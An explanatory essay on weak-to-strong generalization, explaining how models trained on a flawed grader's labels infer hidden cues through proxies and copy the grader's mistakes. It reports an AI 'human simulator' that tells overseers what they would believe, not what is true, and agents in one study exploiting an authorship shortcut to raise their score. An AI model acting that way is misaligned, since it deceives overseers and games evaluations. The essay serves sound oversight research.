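# How strong AI models infer the grading cues hidden from them

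## Why a grader's cues are hidden from the model being trained

Many AI models learn part of what they do from labels, which are verdicts such as "correct", "unsafe" or "better than the other answer" attached to examples. The *grader* is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. Many of a grader's mistakes follow a pattern. A tired grader may give credit for confident prose, go easy on a familiar topic, or trust an author with a good reputation. A *cue* is a feature like these that influences the grader's labels but isn't the quality being graded. A student trained on the labels can learn the grader's reaction to the cue along with everything else.

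One proposed remedy is *withholding*, in which developers show the grader a cue but leave it out of the student's inputs, hoping that the mistakes it causes will then look like noise. Suppose a grader marks answers on a technical forum right or wrong, and can see each author's name and whether they have an "expert" badge. The grader passes wrong answers from badge-holders more often than equally wrong answers from unknown authors. Developers then train a model on these marks to judge answers, giving it only the answer text. Whether the model still learns to favor badge-holders depends on what the text reveals about the author.

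### A strong student and a weaker grader

The problem grows as models become more capable than the people who grade them. Developers of chat assistants use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and training reinforces the ones they prefer. Usually a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences and supplies the reward. RLHF works less well when people struggle to tell a good response from a bad one, for example when the response is a million lines of intricate code.

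In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this line of work. They studied the difficulty early by using a small model in place of the human. They took a small general-purpose model and trained it further on correct labels to make it the grader. The grader then labelled new examples, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct labels to measure the best it could do, which they call the ceiling.

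To score the result they defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − grader's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − grader's accuracy)

Suppose the grader gets 70% of items right and the large model, trained on correct labels, gets 90%. If the student gets 80% after training on the grader's labels, it has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches the grader, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the large model trained on correct labels.

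Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute, on three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, covering areas such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak graders, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest graders but could pass 40% when grader and student were close in size. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually only about 10%. This last result is discouraging because RLHF depends on predicting human preferences.

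PGR measures how much accuracy the student failed to reach, but not whether it fell short because it learned the task badly or because it learned the grader's habits well. To separate these, Burns and colleagues also counted how often the student gave the same verdict as its grader. Suppose our student, with 80 right answers out of 100, also agrees with the grader on 80 items. With yes-or-no labels, it must have repeated 15 of the grader's 30 mistakes and added 5 of its own. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the grader's own accuracy on all three kinds of task, which can only happen if the student matches the grader on some items the grader got wrong. Some of those matches could come from items that are hard for any model, but Burns and colleagues read them as imitation, and the course of training supports that reading. When the student was much larger than the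 grader, its true accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once, as though it had learned the task first and the grader's habits later.

Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions of its own, even when they contradict the labels, reduced its imitation of the grader. With the smallest grader and the largest student, the term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help in every case, and it sometimes hurt when the gap between student and grader was small.

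Researchers still use PGR, though the 2023 models are long out of date. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset, with two small open models as grader and student, and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and the gain was within the noise. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 is probably specific to that dataset and pair of models. There is still no general way to get the truth out of a flawed grader's labels.

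### The truth, or a forecast of the grader

A student model trained on a grader's labels can learn which answers are right or which answers the grader will call right. These two rules give the same labels wherever the grader is correct.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the two rules names that are still used. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating many sensors and locks. The owners see only a camera picture. The AI contains a model that predicts what the camera will show, and the owners train an add-on, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply labels only for simple situations that they understand. The owners want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which puts the prediction model's information about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* instead predicts what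 a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Christiano and colleagues point out that any labelling mistake favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake while the translator loses marks for the correct answer. Flawless labels remove that advantage, but the two reporters then fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one training will produce.

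Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which others and what an agent can observe when it answers. They define an honest agent as one that reports the value that is most probable according to its own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator*, their broader version of the human simulator, reports whatever the evaluator believes. If the evaluator is right about everything during training but wrong about something outside it, both agents earn full reward in training. A method that judges agents by their answers may therefore produce either one, so even perfect feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty.

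The theorem depends on several assumptions. The developers and the AI must share one set of variables, the questions may only be about the value of a variable, and the agent must not be mistaken about what it observes. The most important assumption, which the paper's abstract omits, is that the training method is *indifferent*, meaning it doesn't favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training. Real training may well favor some agents. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the grader's errors than smaller ones did, though they had more capacity to copy them and every incentive to do so. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show how often training will go wrong.

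For graders who do err in training, Friedl and colleagues prove something harsher. If the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes, every agent that maximises its training reward is an evaluation simulator. Here the proof asks for more: a single decision with a single reward, an answer that changes nothing in the world except that reward, and an environment in which the best answer shifts when circumstances do. Their definition of "learnable" matters more for withholding than these conditions. Write *x* for everything the agent can see, *Y* for the truth and *E* for the evaluator's verdict. A mistake is learnable when

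most probable value of *E* given *x* ≠ most probable value of *Y* given *x*

The definition refers only to the agent's inputs. Even if an evaluator always makes the same mistake, for a reason any onlooker could name, the mistake does not count as learnable if *x* contains no information about that reason. Friedl and colleagues add that when mistakes are noisy in this sense, the agent "may still be incentivised to be honest".

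### Hiding the cue

Hiding the grader's cues from the model being trained is meant to make the grader's mistakes look like noise to the model instead of a pattern it can learn.

1. The grader errs because of a cue. A wrong answer passes because its author has a badge.
2. The developers delete the cue from the student's inputs. The grader keeps it, perhaps because the marks already exist, or because badge-holders are right more often than others and the badge helps on the whole.
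3. To the student, the mistakes now look random. Of two equally wrong answers one passes and the other fails, and the text offers no reason.
4. Random errors average out. Over many examples the student cannot fit the stray marks one by one, so it settles on the verdict that answers of that kind usually get, which is the correct one.

The plan assumes that the developers know the cue, because they can't delete a column they haven't thought of. Burns and colleagues class their own problem as an especially hard case of removing bias from data because the bias is unknown. The fourth step also requires that the grader mark only a minority of answers of any given kind incorrectly. If the grader passed most wrong answers on some subject, the student's best forecast for those answers would be the wrong verdict, with or without the badge.

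Theory gives the plan some support. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by a linear rule and find that such a student inherits the part of the grader's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. They construct two situations in which the graders have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the graders' largest error runs in a direction that the student can represent. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of linear regression, the student similarly copies the teacher's error on what it has learned and strongly damps the error elsewhere. Neither result carries over directly to a language model, whose training is not linear in the labels. But in small experiments with artificial graders, Burns and colleagues found that students do better when the errors are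 harder to imitate.

A grader with a bad habit that the student cannot see may thus do the student less harm than a more accurate grader whose errors the student can reproduce. Withholding the cue is meant to hide the habit, on the assumption that nothing left in the student's inputs predicts the cue.

In the forum example, the premise that hiding the badge keeps the student from learning it looks doubtful, because people with expert badges probably write differently from newcomers. They may use the vocabulary of the trade, mention version numbers, skip the apologies, and answer more often on some subjects than others. Each of these is a *proxy*, a feature still in the inputs from which the student can partly or wholly infer the cue. This can cause harm even if the student has no concept of a badge. If answers written in a certain style pass more often than their content deserves, the grader's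 mistake can be predicted from the text. It is then a *predictable error*, and if the prediction is strong enough to change the most probable mark, the error is learnable in Friedl and colleagues' sense.

Wen and colleagues came across a leak of this type while trying to prevent another. Their coding task was to judge whether a program was correct, and they used programs from various language models so that no single model's style would bias the data. The agents grouped the programs by the model that had written them, worked out which groups contained more correct ones, and used that as a shortcut. Authorship was therefore *recoverable*, meaning that the remaining inputs predicted it. But the agents were searching for shortcuts with a score to guide them, and a student in ordinary training might have made little use of the same information. How much a trained student's outputs depend on a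 cue that it can infer is a separate quantity, its *reliance* on the cue.

Burns and colleagues expected the danger to grow as students become more capable. Their students had no special practice in imitating small models, whereas future models that learn from human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. They warned that their results may therefore be too optimistic. A future student reading the forum's answers will have seen a lot of expert prose and many readers deferring to it.

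## What the model learns when labels depend on a cue it cannot see

With enough data, a student learns the average label for each kind of input it can tell apart. If the grader's labels depend on a cue the student cannot see, each average depends on how often the cue occurs with that kind of input, so the cue still affects what the student learns.

Suppose the grader passes 5% of the wrong answers written by people without a badge. Being right adds 40 percentage points to an answer's pass rate, and a badge adds 50:

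mean score = 0.05 + 0.4 (if the answer is right) + 0.5 (if the author has a badge)

In this example, wrong answers from badge-holders pass 55% of the time, while right answers from everyone else pass 45% of the time. Badge-holders write half of all the answers and are right as often as everyone else, so the badge carries no information about quality.

The student sees only the text. To keep its task easy, we assume it can always tell from the text whether an answer is right. It can also tell whether an answer sounds expert or plain, which predicts whether the writer has a badge with 80% accuracy, because badge-holders wrote 80% of the expert-sounding answers and 20% of the plain ones.

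Badge-holders wrote 80 of every 100 wrong answers that sound expert. The grader passes 55% of those 80, which is 44, and 5% of the other 20, which is 1. The student can't see who wrote each answer, but it can see that 45 in 100 pass, so its best prediction for a wrong answer that sounds expert is 0.45. For every 100 right answers that sound plain, the grader passes 19 of the 20 by badge-holders and 36 of the 80 by other authors, so the student's best prediction is 0.55.

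### The formula

Write *L* for the grader's label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), *x* for what the student sees, and *c* for the cue. E[*L* | *x*] is the average label among inputs that look like *x*. (The E here means "average" and has nothing to do with the evaluator's verdict *E* in Friedl and colleagues' definition.) If the student predicts a score *s* for *x*, its expected squared error is

E[(*L* − *s*)² | *x*] = Var(*L* | *x*) + (E[*L* | *x*] − *s*)²

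The first term is the scatter of the labels, which the student can't change. The second is zero when *s* equals the average label, so training pushes the student toward that value. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for yes-or-no labels, pushes it toward the same value. If a share *p* of the labels are passes, the expected loss is −*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*), which is lowest at *s* = *p*.

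Splitting the average by the value of the cue gives the central formula:

E[*L* | *x*] = Σ over *c* of E[*L* | *x*, *c*] × P(*c* | *x*)

The first factor is the grader's average label for inputs that look like *x* and come with cue *c*. The second is the share of inputs like *x* that come with that cue. For wrong answers that sound expert, the formula gives 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.45, which matches the count.

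P(*c* | *x*) is an inference about the author from the text. Nobody asks the student to make this inference, but ordinary fitting trains it to predict the average label for each text, and that average depends on P(*c* | *x*). Deleting the badge column removes *c* from the inputs but doesn't change those averages.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) derive this formula for insurance in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. European law forbids insurers to set prices by gender. An insurer can drop gender from its model and charge each customer the average claim given everything else it knows, which they call the unawareness price. That average contains the probability of each gender given the other information, so the price still depends on a guess about gender. They write that complex models often make this inference implicitly during fitting. Their companion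 paper, *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022), notes that large neural networks can approximate any sufficiently regular regression model. A large network can therefore come close to the average in the formula, including the part due to the hidden attribute.

An insurer's model learns from actual claims, so inferring gender makes its predictions more accurate, though it may be unfair. The grader's marks, however, are partly mistaken, so a student that infers the badge gets better at predicting the marks but can get worse at judging the answers.

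The formula also shows that a cue can leak without doing harm. Harm occurs only if the grader's labels change with the cue and the share of inputs with the cue changes with *x*. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case with two permitted inputs, one of which has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute. The average claim depends only on the other input, so the price that ignores the attribute equals the price that uses it. Similarly, a student could identify badge-holders from their prose with near certainty, and this would do no harm if the grader never reacted to badges.

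### The same average in robots and reward models

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents know this result from imitation learning, in which a student copies a teacher's actions. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that a student trained by cross-entropy to copy a teacher with extra information learns the teacher's average action given what the student sees. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable".

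In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and always walks towards it, but the student sees only nearby squares. While both ends are out of view, the student learns to go left or right with equal probability, because half of the teachers it has copied went each way from there. Once an end comes into view, the student can tell where the goal is and does exactly what the teacher would do. Withholding a cue is meant to keep the student from learning what the teacher knew, but every proxy for the cue in the student's inputs moves it towards matching the teacher.

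Averaging can also discard useful knowledge. In another of their examples, an agent chooses among four doors. One has a code lock and a reward of 1 behind it. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and only the teacher knows which door has the reward. The teacher always opens the best door. A student that copies it picks among the three unlocked doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. If badges were good evidence of quality, a student trained without them would similarly lose some of what the grader knew.

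Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers instead of scores, and this changes how they average over a cue they cannot see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's inputs. It shows that least-squares training on scores converges to the average score over the hidden context. Standard training on comparisons instead ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that the grader prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

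Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. "Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Poorer customers benefit greatly from the information. The average benefit favours including it, but the Borda count, which scores an answer by how often it is preferred to the alternatives, favours leaving it out.

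### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians have a version of the formula for straight-line models, which economists call *omitted-variable bias*. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents it as a comparison of two regressions. The long regression predicts an outcome from all the variables, and the short regression leaves one out. The coefficient on a variable that stays in is then

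short coefficient = long coefficient + (change in the omitted variable per unit of the included one) × (long coefficient of the omitted variable)

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds in any dataset. The second term in the sum is the included variable's indirect link to the outcome through the omitted variable.

In the forum example, the long regression predicts the grader's label from correctness, style and badge, with coefficients of 0.4, 0 and 0.5. Style has no effect of its own because the grader reacts to the badge and not to the prose. Let *r* be the accuracy with which style gives away the badge. Expert-sounding answers then come from badge-holders with probability *r* and plain ones with probability 1 − *r*, a difference of 2*r* − 1. When the developers drop the badge, the coefficient on style becomes

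0 + (2*r* − 1) × 0.5

At *r* = 0.8, the student adds 0.3 to an answer's score for sounding expert, although the grader gave no credit for it. Correctness keeps its coefficient of 0.4 because, in this example, it is unrelated to style and badges.

*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the analysis of omitted-variable bias from linear models to flexible machine-learning models used to estimate the effect of one variable on an outcome. An omitted variable has less room to bias the estimate when the observed variables explain more of the outcome. But the bias can grow when the observed variables explain more of the variable whose effect is being estimated, because that leaves less independent variation for estimating the effect.

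### When a better reader is a worse judge

The bonus for sounding expert grows with *r*, and at *r* = 0.9 it reaches 0.4, which equals the bonus for being right. Above that, the student scores wrong answers that sound expert higher than right answers that sound plain. The table gives the score it learns for each kind of answer.

| Accuracy *r* of inferring the badge from style | Wrong answer, sounds expert | Right answer, sounds plain |
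|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (style reveals nothing) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1 (style reveals everything) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The accuracy *r* depends on the student as well as on the text. The formula still holds if *x* stands for what the student can extract from an answer rather than for the answer itself. A small model might detect only that an answer is long and formal, while a larger one might also detect its vocabulary, punctuation habits and mistakes that only experienced programmers make. Given the same answers and labels, the larger model has the higher *r*. If *r* is 0.95 for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one, the larger model ranks the answers worse.

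The effect on verdicts is more abrupt. The grader in this example is right 70% of the time. Suppose the student passes every answer that it scores above 0.5. While *r* is below 0.9, the student judges every answer correctly, so withholding the badge works and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 1. When *r* is above 0.9, the student passes every answer that sounds expert and fails every answer that sounds plain. Style is unrelated to correctness here, so the student is right only half the time, which is worse than the grader, and the PGR is about −0.67.

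The grader's mistakes also become learnable, in Friedl and colleagues' sense, at this threshold, because a pass is the most probable mark for a wrong answer that sounds expert only when *r* is above 0.9. On a real forum, *r* would vary from answer to answer, so the student's accuracy would fall gradually, starting with the answers whose style most clearly reveals the author.

In general, if being right adds *a* to the grader's mean score and the cue adds *b*, the order reverses when

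*r* > ½ (1 + *a* / *b*)

If the grader weighs correctness at least as heavily as the cue, no value of *r* can reverse the model's preference for correct answers. A reversal is possible only when the grader reacts more strongly to the cue than to correctness, which is most likely when correctness is hard to judge.

The threshold of 0.9 also assumes that the student can always tell right answers from wrong ones, and it falls if the student can't. Suppose the student can tell them apart only 75% of the time and half of all answers are right. An answer that looks right then scores on average only 0.2 more than one that looks wrong, instead of 0.4, and sounding expert outweighs looking right once *r* passes 0.7. The student is therefore most likely to favor sounding expert over looking right on questions where the author is easier to identify than the right answer.

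Training on comparisons can lower the threshold too. Suppose the grader always picks the answer with the higher mean score. It then always prefers a wrong answer with a badge (0.55) to a right one without (0.45), even though the scores are close. If half of all answers are right, the Borda counts give a threshold of *r* = 0.75. At *r* = 0.8, a student trained on scores still ranks right answers above wrong ones, but a student trained on comparisons ranks the wrong expert-sounding answer higher. A less consistent grader would move the threshold back up.

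### When hiding the cue works

Now suppose that badge-holders are right more often than other people but write no differently. They write 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Once the student knows whether an answer is right, it can learn nothing more about the author from the text. Right answers get an average score of 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, and wrong ones get 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. Every right answer now ranks above every wrong one. The gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.6 because a right answer is now also more likely to come from a badge-holder.

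The text does carry information about the badge in this case: a student could guess the author's status from the answer's correctness and do better than chance. The guess does no harm because it depends only on the thing the student is supposed to judge. The condition is that the cue must be *independent of the inputs given the truth*:

P(*c* | *x*, truth) = P(*c* | truth)

In the forum example, this means that once you know whether an answer is right, you can't learn anything more from its text about whether the writer has a badge.

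Work on noisy labels explains why this condition protects the ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, start from a formula for the average of labels that contain mistakes. In the terms of the forum example it is

E[*L* | *x*] = (pass rate of right answers like *x*) × P(right | *x*) + (pass rate of wrong answers like *x*) × P(wrong | *x*)

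If the cue is independent of the inputs given the truth, and the grader responds only to the truth and the cue, the pass rates for right and wrong answers don't vary with *x*. In the harmless case they are 0.85 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones, so the learned score is 0.25 + 0.6 × P(right | *x*). The grader's mistakes shrink and shift the scores but don't change their order, even when the student is unsure which answers are right. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper by Menon and others with first showing that, with such fixed error rates, training for the best ranking on corrupted labels has the same solution as training on clean ones.

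When the text leaks the badge, the pass rates vary with *x*. At *r* = 0.95, wrong answers pass 52.5% of the time if they sound expert and 7.5% of the time if they sound plain. Menon and colleagues point out that error rates that vary this way need not preserve the order.

A second condition is that right answers must still pass more often than wrong ones overall. If badges were over 80 percentage points more common among wrong answers than right ones, wrong answers would score higher even though the text revealed nothing else about the author. Together, the conditions preserve the ranking but not every verdict. If every author had a badge, right answers would score 0.95 and wrong ones 0.55, so a student that passed everything above 0.5 would pass every answer. That matters for a student that issues verdicts, but much less for a reward model, which only has to put answers in the right order.

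Independence given the truth is enough to protect the ranking but isn't always necessary. At *r* = 0.8 the forum example violates it, and right answers still rank first. Menon and colleagues also prove that the ranking survives if mistakes are most common where the truth is most uncertain, provided the two error rates satisfy a further technical condition. A grader who errs mostly on borderline answers makes mistakes that are partly predictable from the text but don't favour one kind of author. In one test, they trained a simple least-squares model to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping about 30% of the labels, mostly on easily confused digits. The model still classified about 94% of the test images correctly.

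Two conditions from other fields sound similar but don't help here. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) restates the insurance condition, which is that hiding an attribute has no side effect if the outcome doesn't depend on it once the other information is known. For a grader, this would mean that badges don't affect marks beyond what the text already accounts for, and then there would be little reason to hide them. In imitation learning, *RAIL* (2026) shows that a student can match its teacher exactly if the teacher's action doesn't depend on its private information once the student's own view is known. The forum meets this condition when style reveals the badge completely, and the student then copies all the grader's mistakes. The condition suits robot designers, who want to close the gap between student and teacher, but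 hiding the badge only works if a gap remains.

This condition is hard to meet with real text. Badge-holders on a forum would have to write their right answers just as newcomers do, with the same vocabulary, length, tone and choice of subject. To address the problem in insurance, Lindholm and colleagues replace P(*c* | *x*) with the same fixed share for everyone. This breaks the link between text and cue but requires a model that has seen the cue.

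### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a student with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit any pattern, trained until it finds the best fit. The theorems of Menon, Weihs and Siththaranjan and their colleagues rely on some version of these assumptions. Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is generally not guaranteed to reach the best fit.

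With limited data, a student can miss a weak leak. At *r* = 0.55, wrong answers pass 32.5% of the time if they sound expert and 27.5% if they sound plain. It takes about 670 wrong answers of each style to distinguish a difference that small from chance at two standard errors. At *r* = 0.8 the difference is 30 points, and about 17 of each are enough. These counts assume that the relevant feature is already identified. A student that has to find it among thousands of others needs more examples, but strong leaks still take relatively few, and a training set for a reward model can easily contain enough of them.

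Developers also often stop training before the model fits the labels as closely as it could, to keep it from memorising the training data. This may reduce the student's reliance on a cue, but only if the student learns the task before it learns the grader's habits, as Burns and colleagues' students seemed to do in reward modelling.

That order isn't guaranteed, because neural networks may learn simple features before complicated ones. Signs of expertise such as vocabulary and version numbers are easy to spot, while checking whether code is right can take several steps of reasoning. Suppose a student has learned to recognise expert style but not yet correctness, and that half of all answers are right. At *r* = 0.8, it scores every expert-sounding answer 0.65 and every plain one 0.35. By the formula, a fully trained student would still rank right answers above wrong ones at this value of *r*,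 but this student ranks answers only by style.

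## Experiments with predictable and unpredictable grader errors

According to the formula, a student with enough data copies the grader mistakes it can predict from its inputs and averages out the rest. Burns and colleagues tested both claims in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using artificial graders so they could choose the kind of mistake.

Burns and colleagues turned SciQ, a dataset of science questions, into yes-or-no items. They ran the items through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Each number served as one feature of an item. The grader and the student were both *linear probes*, simple classifiers that give each feature a weight and add up the results. The grader could use only the first *k* features, while the student could use those and more. Each grader learned from 10,000 correctly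 labeled items, then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

The student could reproduce everything the grader did by giving its own extra features no weight. It was hardly more accurate than the grader, and it agreed with the grader much more often than the grader was right, so it had learned many of the grader's mistakes. Agreement fell a little short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

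They then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, so that nothing about an item predicted whether its label was wrong. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

In the forum example, these two results correspond to a writing style that reveals the badge completely and one that reveals nothing about it. The comparison is inexact because these graders' mistakes came from seeing less than the student did, while a forum grader's mistakes come from seeing something extra.

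### Why added noise doesn't help

Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of mistake by taking the labels of a grader that used only the first 300 features and flipping some of them at random. A student with access to all the features reached roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature grader, because it filtered out the random flips but kept the grader's own mistakes.

Suppose a grader labels 80% of items correctly, and 20% of its labels are then flipped at random, leaving 68% correct. On the kinds of item the grader gets wrong, 80% of the labels are still wrong, so the student learns the wrong answer as the most probable label. The student ends up 80% accurate. If the same model would reach 90% with correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR), measured from the noisy labels, is (80 − 68) ÷ (90 − 68), or about 0.55. This PGR looks good even though the student has learned all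 of the grader's predictable errors.

Random mistakes therefore help only if they replace the predictable ones. Scrambling some labels or hiring a careless second grader adds random mistakes without removing the predictable ones. Withholding a cue from the student can replace only the predictable mistakes caused by that cue. If the forum grader favors both badges and long answers, and the developers hide only the badge, the student will at best average out the badge mistakes and will still learn to favor long answers.

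### Six kinds of mistake at the same accuracy

On their language datasets, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels fixed and varied which items had them. They compared six sets of labels:

- the labels of a real small model
- correct labels, flipped on randomly chosen items
- correct labels, flipped on the longest items
- correct labels, flipped on the shortest items
- correct labels, flipped on the items about which the large model, after training on correct labels, was least confident
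- correct labels, flipped on the items that this large model got right with the most confidence

The students' gains differed widely, although all six sets of labels were equally accurate. With the small model's labels, students often improved at first and then started copying its mistakes. When the longest items had the wrong labels, students started copying the mistakes much sooner. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

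Length is easy to learn because a student can read it directly from the item, so this test shows what happens when a cue is fully recoverable. A real grader is more likely to give long answers extra credit than to reverse its verdict on every one of them, so students might copy the error more slowly in practice. Burns and colleagues also warn against being reassured by results with random flips. They point out that it is easy to pick mistakes a student can overcome, but the mistakes that matter for supervising stronger models are the ones people make.

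Grader accuracy can also mislead developers who combine several graders. Li and Cai prove that if graders are weighted according to their own errors, the student's error can be any number of times larger than it would be with the best weights for that student.

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a line to every prompt that stated the grader's verdict and asked the student what it thought. Ordinary training gave an average PGR of 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. With the extra term that rewards confident predictions, the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the term still produced real gains on several tasks. The student can fit every label in this test by copying the verdict from the prompt. A deleted badge would never reveal the verdict this fully, because the verdict depends only partly on the badge.

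### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

By contrast, in the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, where the grader was a real small model, larger students agreed with the grader less often than smaller ones did, especially on items the grader had got wrong. This happened even without early stopping.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting a smaller pretrained model's mistakes, at least when it has relatively little training data. They point to earlier work on knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Researchers there also found it surprisingly hard to make the learning model match the other's predictions, even when it had enough capacity.

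Theorists have proposed other reasons why a student might not copy its grader. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the conditions that earlier explanations depend on: the student has more capacity than the grader, its training includes a heavier or better-suited penalty on complexity, or its training stops before it has absorbed the grader's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that much of this theory is abstract and often doesn't guarantee that practical training will produce the gain.

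Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze the effect of a penalty on large weights in linear models. A grader trained with too light a penalty has fitted some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can often do better. The student can never beat a grader whose penalty was already at or above the best level, because such a grader tends to understate every effect and a further penalty on the student makes this worse. The student gains only when its own training counteracts the kind of mistake the grader makes, and a general penalty on large weights doesn't target a cue like a badge.

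The forum example suggests another reason. A larger student is probably better at inferring the badge, but it is also better at recognising right answers. Suppose a small student does each correctly 75% of the time. Sounding expert then adds 0.25 to an answer's score, and looking right adds only 0.2. For a larger student that infers the badge correctly 85% of the time and always recognises a right answer, sounding expert adds 0.35 and being right adds 0.4. The larger student therefore ranks the answers better, even though it also infers the badge more accurately. Whether a stronger student does better or worse depends on whether its ability to recognise right answers improves faster than its ability to infer the badge.

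On chess puzzles, however, the PGR for a given grader fell as the student got larger. Some students also got worse late in training. If Burns and colleagues had stopped each student at its most accurate point, which can only be identified with correct labels, the PGR would have been about 5 percentage points higher in reward modelling and about 15 points higher on the language tasks. They acknowledge that a student with unlimited data and ordinary training should imitate the grader perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. Their finding about size comes from limited data and short training, and may not hold for a student that learns from far more labels.

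Learning from flawed labels did not seem to erase the student models' knowledge, and it made correct answers easier to read from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear probes on a large model's activations, and the probes averaged 72% accuracy. After the model had trained on the grader's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%. Fully training the model on correct labels gave 82%.

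The main reason for caution is still the warning by Burns and colleagues that future student models will be better at imitating people. They conjecture that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalise worse. They suggest checking this by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. Children's mistakes should be closer to what a language model has seen in its training text than a small neural network's mistakes are.

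### When the grader and student share mistakes

Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why some tasks gave much larger gains than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether the gain depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are. They measured similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

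Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items would agree on 82% of them by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues paired four graders of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They measured similarity before the students saw the graders' labels. The more similar the two models were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between grader and student. After they controlled for these differences, the correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation.

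Students trained on the grader's labels learned some of its mistakes as well as some useful knowledge. When the grader was wrong and a student model trained on correct labels was right, the students trained on the grader's labels were right 71.9% of the time. On yes-or-no items, this means they repeated the grader's mistake in the other 28% of cases. When the grader was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, they were right 42.2% of the time.

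The similarity measure captures mistakes that the student already makes, not its ability to predict the grader's mistakes. A student might never be swayed by a badge but know exactly when a grader would be. The measure would count the two as dissimilar, yet the student could still learn the grader's habit from the labels. Goel and colleagues say that their result is only a correlation. To show that similarity causes smaller gains, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to its grader without making it less capable.

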